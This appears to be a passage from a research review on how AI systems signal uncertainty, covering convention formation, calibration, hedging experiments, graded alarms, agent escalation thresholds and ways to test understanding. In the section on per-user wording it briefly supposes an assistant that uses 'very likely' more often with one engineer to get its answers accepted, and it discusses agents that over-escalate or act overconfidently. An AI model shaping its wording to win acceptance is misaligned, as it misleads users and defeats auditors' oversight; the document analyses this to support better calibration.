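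The researchers mainly wanted to know whether models shorten their descriptions. With a prompt that asked for informative but concise messages, GPT-5.2 wrote about 1,250 words a round and GPT-5.5 about 710. A prompt that bluntly demanded very short descriptions cut these totals by 63% and 76%, respectively. The two prompts also differed in other ways, so the demand for brevity may not explain the whole reduction. Still, a developer who wants a model to use "likely" to mean 60–80% would probably do better to tell it so than to ask it to be clear about its doubts.

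### Training a model to form conventions

Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, trained a model to form conventions, which prompting had not achieved. Two models played a picture game in which the speaker produced four descriptions of each target. Training favoured the shortest description that the listener understood.

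The trained model, based on Google's Gemma-3-12B, then described pictures to people over 20 rounds. With photographs, its messages became 41% shorter during the game and its listeners about 15% more accurate. With tangrams, the messages became 29% shorter and accuracy rose by 27%. By the fourth time a photograph came up, people responded 52% faster than they did to a model that hadn't learned to adapt. Both parts of the reward mattered, since training for success alone made messages 7% longer over the game, and training for brevity alone left a simulated listener with accuracy close to chance.

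This is the strongest evidence that a model can build a convention that people understand, but the model always spoke and the listener could not propose words. The model's reward resembles the one that Band and colleagues used for confidence statements, which depended on what a reader predicted after reading the text. Nobody has added a history with a particular reader to that reward, which could let the model learn to say less as the reader learned its vocabulary.

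### A robot that teaches its own code

A system can also keep its convention and teach it. In *Communicating Robot Conventions through Shared Autonomy*, Jonnavittula and Losey (2022) had people use a joystick to steer a robot arm towards a soup can or a notepad. The robot tried to guess the target from the joystick movements and then help. When the objects were close together, pointing straight at one was ambiguous, and pointing well to one side of it was clearer. At first, the user doesn't know the convention for which movement stands for which object.

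The robot taught this convention by exaggerating its movements. It worked out which object the person probably wanted and moved the arm in the way that would have made that choice clearest, within a limit that kept the arm useful for the task. In theory, the number of wrong inputs keeps growing slowly when people have to discover a convention alone, but stops growing if they copy a robot that demonstrates it.

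In a study with 27 people, those who had these demonstrations followed the convention more often than those who learned by trial and error. They also did better than people with written instructions in two of three layouts, and when the researchers switched to a deliberately odd code. Eight of the nine people with demonstrations learned the convention within one or two tries. The ninth pushed the joystick the opposite way to cancel the robot's movements. In a new layout where the robot gave no help, none of the three groups changed their steering much, perhaps because they had no reason to exaggerate.

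An assistant could borrow the idea by showing, beside the word "probably", a few past cases in which it used the word and what happened to those bearings. The engineer would learn from these examples what the assistant means by "probably", though this would take longer than the second or two in which a robot's movement can convey its convention.

### Has anyone tried this with uncertainty?

No published experiment appears to have let a person and an AI system both adjust what an uncertainty signal means. The closest studies keep one side fixed. In Li and Steyvers' dot task, the simulated AI drew its confidence figures from fixed distributions, and only the people adapted. In the puzzle study by Poelitz and colleagues, people rated recorded turns, so the AI couldn't respond to them. Arghal and colleagues mention a 2026 position paper by Doula and colleagues that treats an AI's uncertainty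 as a strategic signal but assumes a fixed rule for sending it. The language model in Arghal and colleagues' own study could change its reports, but it had no human partner.

The picture games therefore offer only indirect evidence, and they are probably the easier case. With ten tangrams, a listener who is guessing picks the right one a tenth of the time, so a correct pick is about ten times as likely from someone who understood the description. A bearing described as "probably" sound is only a third more likely to turn out sound if the word means 80% than if it means 60%. The engineer would need to see eight such bearings in a row turn out sound to have evidence as strong as a single correct pick.

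The failures of mixed pairs might matter less for communicating uncertainty, however. A person who describes a tangram figure as a dancer and a model that describes it as triangles have to reconcile their descriptions, but the engineer and her assistant can both count how many bearings lasted. Those counts give them a common scale that the tangram players lacked.

### One usage for everyone or one for each user

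Human conventions hold partly because people who break them suffer for it. Where everyone drives on the right, a driver who switches to the left will soon have an accident. If an assistant starts writing "probably" for 50% chances, the engineer relying on it loses hours of work, but the assistant faces no consequences. There may be little to stop the word's meaning from drifting unless the vendor chooses to keep it constant.

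The vendor could keep one meaning for everybody or let each user have their own. Shih, Sawhney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Critical Role of Conventions in Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration*, designed a way to do the latter without teaching the system its whole job again for each person. Their system has a single module for the task and a small separate module for each partner, and it picks actions by multiplying the probabilities that the two modules give:

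$$\pi_i(a\mid s)\;\propto\;g^{t}(a\mid s)\cdot g^{p}_{i}(a\mid z)$$

Here s is the situation, a is an action, i is the partner, gᵗ is the task module, gᵖᵢ is partner i's module, and z is what the task module passes to the partner module. With a new partner, the system reuses the task module, starts a new partner module and trains both. With a familiar partner and a new task, the aim is to keep the partner module and learn a new task module. The researchers tested this approach on simple coordination games and a small version of the card game Hanabi. In an assistant, the task module could estimate the probability that the bearing is sound, and the partner module could choose the phrase. An engineer who reads "likely" as 65% and a supervisor who reads it as 80% would then get different words for the same estimate.

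People can adjust to partners who use words differently. In *A model of rational interlocutors*, Wu and Cai (2026) review experiments in which British listeners took "bonnet" to mean part of a car when the accent was British and a hat when it was American. The listeners switched meanings even when the speakers alternated at random. Listeners also rely less on the exact words of speakers they consider less competent in the language, and more on their own expectations. If the engineer considers an assistant less competent, she may disregard its "probably" and rely on what she already thinks about the bearing, however carefully the vendor has tailored the word to her.

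A private usage also takes longer to learn. The engineer needs 80 answers to learn what one phrase means, which takes her eight weeks at ten answers a week. Twelve engineers who share one usage can pool their records and have 80 answers within a week. They are also less likely to misread each other's handover notes.

Individual wording would also be harder to audit. Suppose an assistant has learned that one engineer accepts more answers when it writes "very likely", and it starts using the phrase more often with her. An auditor comparing its wording across the site would find twelve different usages and couldn't easily tell whether the assistant was adapting to how each person understands the phrase or just using it to get answers accepted. If it used the phrase the same way with everyone, any drift towards overconfidence would show up in the pooled records.

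It therefore seems better to keep the probability behind each word the same for everyone and adapt other things to the user, such as how much explanation to give. If a reader keeps misreading a word, the assistant can put its probability range beside it. This helps her, and anyone she forwards the message to can still read it correctly.

### What an update does to a learned meaning

Conventions are partly specific to the partner, and replacing the model replaces the partner. In follow-up games by Zeng and colleagues, GPT-5.2 did worse at matching baskets with Gemini 3 Pro or Claude Opus 4.5 than with a copy of itself. In one pairing with Claude, accuracy fell from 25% to 8%. They ran each combination at most twice, so the individual figures are unreliable, but the mixed pairs consistently did worse. Versions from one vendor can differ too. In the follow-up study, with the blunt prompt for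 short descriptions, last-round accuracy was 97.5% for GPT-5.5 and 92.5% for GPT-5.2. An instruction that fixes the meaning of "likely" for one version may need rewriting for the next.

If nobody tells the engineer that the model has been updated, a long record can delay her noticing the change. Suppose 180 of 200 answers marked "probably" were right with the old model, and the new one is right 60% of the time. The accuracy in her log starts at 90% and takes 100 more cases to fall to 80%. Until then, she leaves the twenty-hour pump running when an answer is marked "probably", at an expected loss of eight hours, though opening it would take only four. If she relied on memory instead, she might notice sooner, because recent cases would weigh more.

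*The Signaler-Responder Game* (2024) found a similar problem in simulation. A signaller and a responder each learned by Thompson sampling, in which a learner draws one possibility at random from its current beliefs and acts as if it were true. They reliably reached arrangements that gave both the best reward, but they needed a step that reset their beliefs to keep up when the rewards and costs changed. An engineer can reset her own beliefs by closing her log each time the assistant is updated and starting again from what she expects of assistants in general. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark's speakers likewise started again from general expectations when they met a new listener.

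The vendor can spare her much of that work if it keeps the estimate separate from the wording, as the rewriting methods described earlier do. Before releasing an update, it can run the new model on a fixed set of past cases with known outcomes and refit the correction that matches the model's confidence to its accuracy. "Probably" can then still mean 70%, even if the new model uses the word for different bearings. The vendor will usually need maintenance records from the engineer's employer to find test cases like hers.

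## When do uncertainty signals lead operators to better decisions?

Even if a vendor keeps the meaning of "probably" constant through every update, the word helps the engineer only if it reduces her pumps' downtime. Many experiments address the easier question of whether people trust a system less when it expresses doubt. They usually do, but whether they then make better decisions depends on which answers they stop trusting.

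### Less trust or better-placed trust

Suppose an assistant has called 100 pump bearings sound and is right about 70 of them. Opening a pump takes four hours and prevents it from failing. The table shows the hours lost under four responses, for pumps that lose ten hours when they fail and for pumps that lose twenty.

| Engineer's response | Sound pumps opened | Faulty pumps opened | Hours lost, ten-hour pumps | Hours lost, twenty-hour pumps |
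|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts every verdict | 0 | 0 | 300 | 600 |
| Doubts half the verdicts at random | 35 | 15 | 350 | 500 |
| Doubts mostly the wrong verdicts | 14 | 24 | 212 | 272 |
| Opens every pump | 70 | 30 | 400 | 400 |

Random doubt makes her lose 50 hours on the ten-hour pumps, because a 70% chance is good enough there and she should have left them all running. It saves her 100 hours on the twenty-hour pumps, because she had been trusting the assistant more than the stakes justified. A signal that lowers trust overall can therefore help people who trusted too much, though a rule to check every twenty-hour pump would help them more. Doubt expressed mostly about wrong verdicts saves hours on both kinds of pump.

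Researchers can separate these effects only if they report how often people accept right answers and how often people accept wrong ones. Poelitz and colleagues report both rates in their puzzle study and call the difference "action discrimination."

### How well a model can tell that it is wrong

In the puzzle games described earlier, the person giving instructions couldn't see the AI's board, so a misunderstanding could go unnoticed until the end.

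GPT-4.1 chose the right piece in 53% of 554 recorded placements. The researchers estimated its confidence in each choice in three ways. First, they took the probability the model gave the piece's number when it wrote its move. Second, they flattened those probabilities with temperature scaling, which divides the model's scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities. With their constant of 16.5, odds of 55 to 1 between two pieces shrink to about 1.3 to 1. Third, they asked the model in a separate request to divide its confidence among all 24 pieces.

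| Confidence measure | Average confidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the chosen piece | 0.97 | 0.44 | 0.64 |
| The same, after temperature scaling | 0.53 | 0.16 | 0.62 |
| Belief stated in a separate request | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.65 |

Both corrections removed the overconfidence, but neither made the model noticeably better at separating its right moves from its wrong ones. The differences in AUROC are small enough to be due to chance.

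To find out what raises the model's stated uncertainty, the researchers measured how widely it spread its belief, using entropy:

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i$$

Here pᵢ is the probability the model gives to piece i. Entropy is zero when the model puts all the probability on one piece, 0.69 when two pieces are equally likely, and 3.18 when all 24 are. As the researchers reduced the instructions from a full description to "Place the next piece", the error rate rose from 0% to 77% and entropy rose from 1.29 to 2.77, so the model's uncertainty reflects how vague an instruction is.

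Entropy reflects the presence of similar pieces much less. When look-alikes surrounded the intended piece, errors rose from 19% to 50%, but entropy barely moved. The model's top choice changed on 38% of turns, usually to one of the look-alikes, and its confidence in the new choice was almost as high as in the old one. An assistant with this weakness would express doubt when the engineer forgot to say which pump she meant, but it might confidently mistake a serious fault for a similar, harmless one.

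The models seldom asked questions when they were uncertain, and only GPT-5 asked often enough for a pattern to show. Working from pictures, it asked on 22% of the turns where the recorded placement was wrong and 11% of those where it was right. When given text descriptions of the pieces instead, GPT-5 asked more often, but its questions no longer came mainly on turns with wrong placements.

A system could hedge automatically whenever its entropy is above the median. Across the three models, that rule would have flagged 57% to 68% of wrong placements and 41% to 48% of right ones.

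### Five ways to report the same move

The 210 people in the study played the person giving instructions. For each recorded move, they rated how likely it was to be right and how confident the AI sounded, then chose to accept it, have it undone, ask for an explanation or give a more specific instruction. The researchers randomly gave each person one of five versions of the same moves. The moves came from the early puzzles, where the AI was right only 36% of the time. The table applies each group's acceptance rates to 100 placements, 36 of them right and 64 wrong. A correct decision means accepting a right placement or declining a wrong one.

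| What people saw | Right placements accepted | Wrong placements accepted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's ordinary message | 28 | 50 | 42 |
| Message and a precise description of the piece | 28 | 37 | 55 |
| Description, and hedges on wrong placements only | 27 | 23 | 68 |
| Description, and hedges where the model's entropy was high | 22 | 32 | 54 |
| Ordinary message and a view of the board | 23 | 19 | 68 |

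With the ordinary message, people accepted right and wrong placements at almost the same rate. They made 42 correct decisions, while declining everything would have resulted in 64. The comparison shows how much people trusted a partner that was usually wrong, although declining everything is a poor way to finish a puzzle.

Half of the improvement in rejecting wrong placements came from the precise description, which isn't an uncertainty signal. People rated the AI as equally confident with and without it. They accepted fewer wrong placements because they could compare the piece the AI described with the one they had asked for. The statistical evidence is also stronger for the description than for the hedges, which reduced wrong acceptances further, but only just significantly (p = 0.049).

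The well-aimed hedges appeared on about half of the wrong placements and none of the right ones. Acceptance was 34% for hedged placements, compared with 59% among people who saw only the description. Acceptance was also lower for the unhedged wrong placements (37% against 51%) and for the right placements (74% against 79%, a difference that could be chance). Seeing some hedges may have made people a little more cautious in general, but they became much more cautious about the wrong placements.

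When the researchers used the model's own entropy to decide which placements to hedge, they set the cutoff at 1.34, close to the entropy of four equally likely pieces. Of the resulting hedges, 69% fell on wrong placements, compared with about 64% expected from random hedging, since that was the share of placements that were wrong. People were still less likely to accept hedged placements. They accepted 49% of the right ones, compared with 87% without hedges, and 41% of the wrong ones, compared with 57%. They also accepted slightly more of the wrong placements that had no hedge.

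In the 100 placements, people shown the model's own hedges made five fewer wrong acceptances and six fewer right ones than people shown the description alone. That difference isn't statistically significant, so the study is stronger evidence that these hedges didn't help than that they did harm. They were significantly worse than the well-aimed hedges at helping people tell right from wrong.

Even well-aimed hedges might not improve decisions much when the AI is more accurate. If the AI had been right on 90 of 100 placements and people had accepted right and wrong ones at the same rates as before, they would have made 73 correct decisions with the ordinary message and 72 with the well-aimed hedges. People would presumably have accepted more placements from a more accurate AI, so these figures aren't a forecast. The value of a hedge depends on how many errors there are to catch, and on whether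 accepting a wrong placement does more harm than querying a right one.

People gave the highest smoothness rating to the version in which they accepted the most wrong moves. On a five-point scale, they rated the interaction 4.1 with ordinary messages, 3.3 with well-aimed hedges and 3.0 with a view of the board. A vendor that chose between these versions by asking customers which felt best would therefore pick ordinary messages.

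### Doubt needs somewhere to go

Hedges can improve decisions even when they are unrelated to whether an answer is correct, if they prompt people to check. In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people yes-or-no medical questions they probably couldn't answer on their own. Some had no AI help. Others saw answers from a fictional AI search engine with no hedges, first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but…", or impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but…". The researchers randomly chose which answers to hedge, so hedges appeared on both right and wrong answers.

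People who saw first-person hedges agreed with the system less often and gave more correct answers than people who saw none. An exploratory analysis traced the gain to fewer acceptances of wrong answers, though people still accepted some. The impersonal hedges had similar but weaker effects that weren't statistically significant. (Poelitz and colleagues cite the study as finding no gain in accuracy, but Kim and colleagues report one.)

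The most likely reason is that people who doubted one of the system's answers could check it by following its links to sources. Participants in the puzzle study could see neither the board nor the pieces, so they had nothing to check a misplaced hedge against. Neither study tested this explanation directly, and the two also differ in many other ways.

Accurate confidence scores can fail to improve decisions even when people follow them. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) had 72 participants predict whether individuals in the 1994 American census earned more than $50,000 a year, based on eight facts such as age and occupation. For each of 40 individuals, participants made their own prediction and then chose between it and the AI's. They gained five cents for a right answer and lost two for a wrong one. Half of the participants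 saw the AI's confidence, shown as the number of times out of ten it was correct for similar people.

Without the scores, people chose the AI's prediction about equally often whatever its confidence. With them, people chose it more often when its confidence was above 80%, as designers of such a display would want. But the scores didn't improve people's final accuracy. They also didn't improve it when people had to hand over the decision without seeing the AI's prediction, or when people knew a relevant fact, marital status, that the AI lacked. Each of the eight versions had only nine participants, so the study could have missed a modest gain.

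Confidence scores also had little room to improve decisions. The AI was right 75% of the time and people 65%, and the AI was more accurate at every level of confidence, so the best policy was to accept its prediction every time, regardless of the score. When the AI's confidence was very high, people already agreed with it in most cases, so trusting it more changed few answers. When its confidence was low, people were unsure too, and their guesses were no better than the AI's.

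The engineer could be in the same position. Suppose her assistant is right about only 55% of the bearings it marks as doubtful, and she would be right about 50% of them from the same readings. If she overrules the assistant on those bearings, she does slightly worse. But if she can also put a hand on the casing and listen to the pump, and is then right 80% of the time, she can use the doubtful marks to choose which bearings to check. Zhang and colleagues describe this in terms of error boundaries, the kinds of cases where the person and the AI each tend to fail. A confidence score should help most where the two boundaries differ.

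### Pilots with a view of the system's confidence

Operators of automated equipment often have a second source of evidence, because they can watch whether the advice works. Aviation researchers have studied this with aircraft icing, which can make the wing or the tail stall. The two stalls call for nearly opposite responses, so following the wrong advice can make things worse.

In *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, 27 pilots each flew 20 simulated approaches in icing conditions. Nine had no decision aid, nine had a status display that reported the condition, and nine had a command display that showed how to respond to it. Accurate information from either display improved their handling of the ice, but inaccurate information made them do worse than pilots with no aid, especially with the command display. Pilots who read a diagnosis can still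 compare it with how the aircraft feels before choosing a response, a step that a bare command leaves out.

McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested whether showing pilots a decision aid's changing confidence would help them decide when to follow it. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator, with a neural network advising them on icing. The researchers told half of them only how reliable the system was overall. The other half saw continual updates of the system's confidence in its own performance. According to a presentation by Taylor, the display showed both the current confidence and how it had changed over time.

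The pilots with the updated display had significantly fewer icing-related stalls and judged the system's accuracy more precisely. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working. These reversals are the best sign that the display improved their decisions, since pilots who simply distrusted the aid would have had no reason to change their response at the right moment. Both groups knew something about the system's reliability, so the comparison isolates what case-by-case information adds to a general figure.

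A constant display also competes for attention. Taylor's presentation summarises Okamura and Yamada (2020), who advise showing a cue only when an operator's trust clearly needs correcting. Every cue they tried worked better than no cue. To time such cues, a system has to detect when an operator trusts it too much, which requires a record of both the operator's decisions and its own.

### Alarms that are usually false

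Alarms are uncertainty signals with only two levels, and they illustrate the problem with signaling doubt too often. Designers usually set alarms to go off early, because missing a real fault is worse than a false alarm. If faults are rare, most alarms are then false, and operators begin to ignore them, which researchers call the cry wolf effect.

Suppose that 20 of 1,000 inspections involve a faulty bearing in the pump whose failure loses 20 hours. An alarm that detects 19 of the faults and also sounds for 5% of the healthy bearings will sound 68 times, and only 19 of those alarms, or 28%, will be real. The engineer should still open the pump each time, because a four-hour check is worthwhile when the chance of a fault is above 20%. She spends 272 hours on checks and loses 20 to the fault the alarm missed, a total of 292 hours. If she ignores the alarm because of past false alarms, she loses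 400 hours to the 20 failures.

Likelihood alarms try to prevent this by adding levels. Balaud and Manzey (2015) explain that such alarms have at least three stages, each standing for a different likelihood that something is wrong. A three-stage version of the engineer's alarm might stay silent, show an amber warning or sound a full alarm:

| Signal | Faulty bearings | Healthy bearings | Chance of a fault |
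|---|---|---|---|
| Full alarm | 15 | 5 | 75% |
| Amber warning | 4 | 44 | 8% |
| Silence | 1 | 931 | 0.1% |

She now opens the pump for the 20 full alarms but not for the warnings, and loses 180 hours in all, 80 on checks and 100 from the five faults she misses. A two-level alarm with a stricter threshold would have given her the same result, because she treats an amber warning like silence. The extra level becomes useful if she has a third response. If a fifteen-minute check of noise and temperature identifies the four faults among the amber warnings, she spends 28 hours on those warnings, including opening the pump four times, and her total loss falls to 128 hours.

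Research on graded alarms suggests that adding levels can help operators, but only up to a point. *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* (Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk) starts from evidence that three-level alarms can reduce the problems of two-level ones, because the extra information guides how operators respond. Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey (2019) attribute the benefit to more distinct responses at each level and better separation of true alerts from false ones. They warn that a fourth level could lead people to simplify by responding the same way to the lower levels. They therefore compared three-level and four-level alarms with two kinds of two-level alarm, one with a low threshold for going off and one with a high threshold.

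Graded alarms still disrupt people's other work. Colcombe ran four experiments in which a display of nearby air traffic alerted people while they steered to follow a target or held information in memory. People did worse at both tasks when the system gave more false alarms, and three-level alerts did not make up for this. Each of the engineer's 48 amber warnings would likewise interrupt whatever else she was doing, even if she dismissed most of them at a glance.

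The same arithmetic applies to an assistant that hedges in prose. If its vendor has trained it to be so careful that it adds "I'm not sure" to most answers, nearly all of those warnings will be false alarms. An assistant that reserves "please check this one" for the few answers most likely to be wrong gives the operator a reason to stop, and it can use a milder phrase for answers that need only a quick look.

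### Numbers, colours and reasons for doubt

Putting a range beside a probability word helps readers understand it, but experiments that measure decisions find smaller differences between formats. In three experiments reported in *Displaying uncertainty*, people bought simulated stocks using displays that showed each stock's chance of making a profit as blurred and coloured icons, phrases, numbers or combinations of these. The format made little difference, but people did better when the display divided the chances into finer steps.

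In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems*, Markus, Borowski and Isenhardt (2026) had 104 people answer ten customer emails about a Wi-Fi adapter by picking one of eight prepared replies. An AI ranked the replies, placing the right one first for eight emails and second for the other two. Half of the participants saw a decimal score beside each reply, and the rest saw a traffic light.

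Over all ten emails, people with traffic lights picked the right reply 91% of the time and people with numbers 92%. Neither format reduced the effort that people reported. The formats did have opposite effects on the two emails that the AI got wrong:

| AI's scores for the wrong reply and the right one | Lights for the same replies | Correct with numbers | Correct with lights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.24 | Yellow and red | 51 of 53 | 43 of 51 |
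| 0.57 and 0.43 | Yellow and yellow | 35 of 53 | 45 of 51 |

A red light seems to have put some people off the right reply, while those who saw a score of 0.24 still considered it. In the other email, both replies had yellow lights, so readers had to choose for themselves, but the wrong reply had a slightly higher score and some people who saw the scores chose it. Markus and colleagues suggest much the same explanation, though they can't explain a difference they also found on an email that the AI had ranked correctly. They didn't randomise the order of the emails or which ones the AI got wrong, so the two formats may have differed partly because some emails were harder.

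A colour groups scores into a few categories, so the reader sees only which category a score falls into. This works well when the designer sets the borders between categories at the scores where the operator's decision changes. For the engineer's twenty-hour pump, a light that turns green only above 80% would tell her what to do. For the ten-hour pump, the same light would mislead her, because she would open pumps she ought to leave running, such as one with a 70% chance of being sound. A percentage would work for both pumps if she knows the threshold for each.

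A system can also report why it is uncertain. The uncertainty may come from randomness in the data, since two bearings with identical readings can wear out months apart, or from gaps in what the model has learned, such as when its training data didn't include this make of bearing. In *More Than Confidence Scores*, Asrzad, Tripathi and Li (2026) tested how 240 people reacted to each kind when they predicted health-insurance costs with an AI's help. People relied on the AI less when it expressed either kind of uncertainty than when it expressed none, and randomness in the data reduced their reliance more.

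Operators may be wrong to rely less on an AI when its uncertainty comes from chance than when it comes from missing knowledge. If the uncertainty comes from chance, a person looking at the same data can't expect to do better, so the sensible response is to use the AI's probability as it stands. If the model lacks knowledge, someone else may have it, and an engineer, for example, could call the manufacturer. A drop in reliance alone doesn't show whether people decided better, but a system that tells people its uncertainty is due to chance may also need to tell them that their own guess will be no more certain.

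### When should an agent act and when should it ask?

An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks itself, can signal doubt by handing a decision to a person, which researchers call escalation. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, set out when it should. Escalating costs the person some labour, c_ℓ. A wrong action costs more, c_w, and a right action costs nothing. If the agent has a probability p of being right, acting costs (1 − p)c_w on average, so it should escalate whenever p is below the threshold

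$$\tau^{*}=1-\frac{c_\ell}{c_w}$$

The engineer's own thresholds follow this rule, since 1 − 4/10 is 60% and 1 − 4/20 is 80%. Now suppose her employer lets the assistant either clear the ten-hour pump for another run or pass the decision to her, and she needs one hour to decide. The assistant should clear the pump itself only if it is at least 90% likely to be right. At 85%, clearing it would lose an expected 1.5 hours, more than the hour she would spend deciding.

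The formula assumes that the person always decides correctly. If the engineer also misjudges one case in ten, and her mistakes waste as much time as the assistant's, escalating takes an hour of her work plus an average of one hour lost to her own errors. The threshold then falls from 90% to 80%. It should also be lower if she has so many cases to review that she approves them without looking, much as operators ignore alarms that are usually false.

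An agent that misjudges its own chances of being right unintentionally shifts the threshold for referring a case. If it overestimates them by ten points, it will clear pumps that are only 80% likely to be sound, with an expected loss of two hours each, compared with one hour for a referral. If it underestimates them by ten points, it will refer every case, because even a pump that is certain to be sound will seem at most 90% likely to be.

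By the same rule, GPT-4.1's low rate of asking questions in the puzzle looks hard to justify. Its moves were right 53% of the time, so acting without asking made sense on average only if a question burdened the person nearly half as much as a wrong placement did.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured when eight models escalate. The models had to predict real human decisions, including whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would call a comment toxic and which of two films someone would prefer. The prompt included a hint of known accuracy, such as that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 had been successful. After each prediction, the model chose whether to implement it or escalate. The researchers fitted a straight line relating how often the model escalated to the accuracy of the hint, and used it to find the accuracy at which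 the model escalated half the time.

| Model | Accuracy at which it escalated half the time |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | above 100% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | above 100% |

A figure above 100% means that, according to the fitted line, the model would escalate more than half the time even with a perfect hint. The researchers hadn't told the models how to weigh errors against escalations, so none of these thresholds is wrong in itself. An employer who deploys an agent without giving it this information gets whatever threshold the model happens to have. Neither a model's size nor its family predicted its threshold. When a prediction was 70% likely to be right, GPT-5-mini would usually go ahead and GPT-5-nano would usually escalate, although both come from OpenAI.

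The models' estimates of their own accuracy were also wrong. The researchers inferred these estimates by withholding the hint and comparing how often each model then escalated with its earlier behaviour. The estimates ranged from 76% to 97% across models, while average accuracy was between 75% and 80%. GPT-5-mini's average estimate of 80% was close to its actual accuracy of 78% because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. Its estimate was 38 points too low for one group of loan applications and 27 points too high for one group of comments.

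Telling a model how much worse a wrong answer is than escalating can help it choose between answering and escalating. Researchers told two models that a wrong answer was four times as bad as escalating, which means a model should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right. They measured how often each model made the better choice, with and without lengthy reasoning before answering.

| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
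|---|---|---|
| Neither costs nor extra reasoning | 62% | 65% |
| Costs stated | 64% | 76% |
| Extra reasoning | 62% | 73% |
| Costs stated and extra reasoning | 79% | 87% |

They then trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples showing how to take the accuracy from the hint, multiply the chance of error by its cost and compare the result with the cost of escalating. After training, the model made almost no mistakes, even on the film task, which the training had left out. But when the researchers removed the hint, the model made up an accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%, and did the arithmetic correctly with that figure. At the four-to-one cost ratio, it then chose correctly only 48% to 68% of the time. A model can learn the cost rule easily, but it still needs a sound estimate of p, and an engineer's assistant gets no hint about how often it will be right about this bearing.

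That estimate is harder to make when an agent works through many steps. Suppose an assistant plans a maintenance shutdown in ten steps and is 95% likely to get each one right. If it escalates only when its confidence in a step falls below 90%, it never escalates. Yet the whole plan has only a 60% chance of being right if the errors are independent. That figure could be as high as 95% if the errors tend to occur together, or as low as 50% if they never do. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) shows formally that confidence can be calibrated at every step without being calibrated for the whole task.

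They also measured four models on tasks of up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the step number. Averaging over all the steps hid overconfidence late in the tasks. An employer who relies on an agent's own doubts to trigger escalation should therefore also require a person's approval at fixed points, at least before any step that can't be undone.

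## How can one test that a signal is understood?

Even when an assistant writes "probably sound" at the right moments, the engineer may read too much or too little into the phrase, or understand it and not act on it. A tester can ask her what number the phrase conveys, how likely she thinks the answer is to be right, or what she would do with the pump, and can ask again a month later. These tests are listed from easiest to hardest to run, and the harder ones give better evidence of what would happen in a pump room.

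### What a pass proves

A translation test asks readers what number a phrase conveys. *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (Belem, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) tested 14 phrases on 94 people, using sentences such as "Sonia believes it is unlikely it will rain today". Participants estimated the probability Sonia had in mind, in steps of five percentage points. The 60 statements concerned things that participants couldn't know, such as whether somebody's boss had two pets, to keep their own opinions out of the answers as far as possible. A tester of the pump assistant should likewise ask "What chance does the assistant give this bearing?" An engineer who distrusts the assistant might answer 70% to that question but 50% to "What are the bearing's chances?"

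Passing a translation test shows that a user knows what the assistant means, unless the range appeared beside the word, in which case she may have copied it. The test doesn't show whether she believes the assistant or whether the assistant is right about the bearing.

In a forecast test, readers estimate how likely the answer is to be right, and the tester scores their estimates against what happened. Band and colleagues define linguistic calibration in terms of such forecasts, so a text can pass with one reader and fail with another. A good score doesn't show that the signal helped, because the engineer may have forecast well from her knowledge of pumps or from the vibration readings in the message. The tester therefore needs a second group that sees the same messages without the signal. Even if the engineer forecasts well, she may not act on her forecast and may still restart a pump she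 has doubts about.

An action test records whether people accept an answer, check it or reject it. People can choose well without understanding the signal. Suppose "probably" means 70% and the engineer treats it as permission to skip the check. She is right to leave the ten-hour pump running but wrong to leave the twenty-hour pump running, so she would pass a test that used only ten-hour pumps. An engineer who opens every pump never leaves a faulty one in service, so the tester also has to count the sound pumps she opened. Where people only say what they would do, as in the 210-person puzzle study, the test measures their intentions rather than their actions.

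A durability test repeats any of these tests after a delay, on a new topic, with new readers or after a model update. If scores fall after an update, either the readers have forgotten what the phrases mean or the new model uses them differently. The tester can tell which by mixing archived messages from the old version with messages from the new one. Readers who have forgotten will do worse on both, while readers whose assistant has changed will do worse only on the new messages. A steady score doesn't prove that readers understand the signal, since someone who always misreads "probably" as 90% will give the same answer next month. It also doesn't show that scores would hold up under changes the tester didn't try.

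### Scoring a forecast

The usual score for a forecast test is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier published in 1950 for weather forecasts. It is the average squared distance between the forecast f and the outcome o, where o is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong:

$$\mathrm{BS}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(f_i-o_i)^2$$

Lower Brier scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, like the logarithmic reward that Band and colleagues used in training, so people have no reason to exaggerate.

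Suppose an assistant labels 100 answers "likely" and 60 are right. Readers expect 80 to be right, so they forecast 80% for each. Every right answer adds (0.8 − 1)², or 0.04, and every wrong answer adds 0.8², or 0.64. The total is 60 × 0.04 + 40 × 0.64 = 28, and the Brier score is the average per answer, 0.28. Forecasting 50% every time would have given the readers a better score, 0.25.

If they had forecast 60%, they would have scored 0.24. Nobody can get below that from the word alone, because the assistant used the same word for the 60 right answers and the 40 wrong ones. The other 0.04 comes from the gap of 20 points between what readers expected and what happened:

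$$0.28=0.6\times0.4+(0.8-0.6)^2$$

Disagreement among readers adds to the score. Yeh and colleagues show that the expected Brier score for a single answer is the variance of the readers' forecasts plus the squared distance between their average forecast and the outcome. If half the readers expect 70 right answers and the other half 90, the average is still 80, but the score rises to 0.29.

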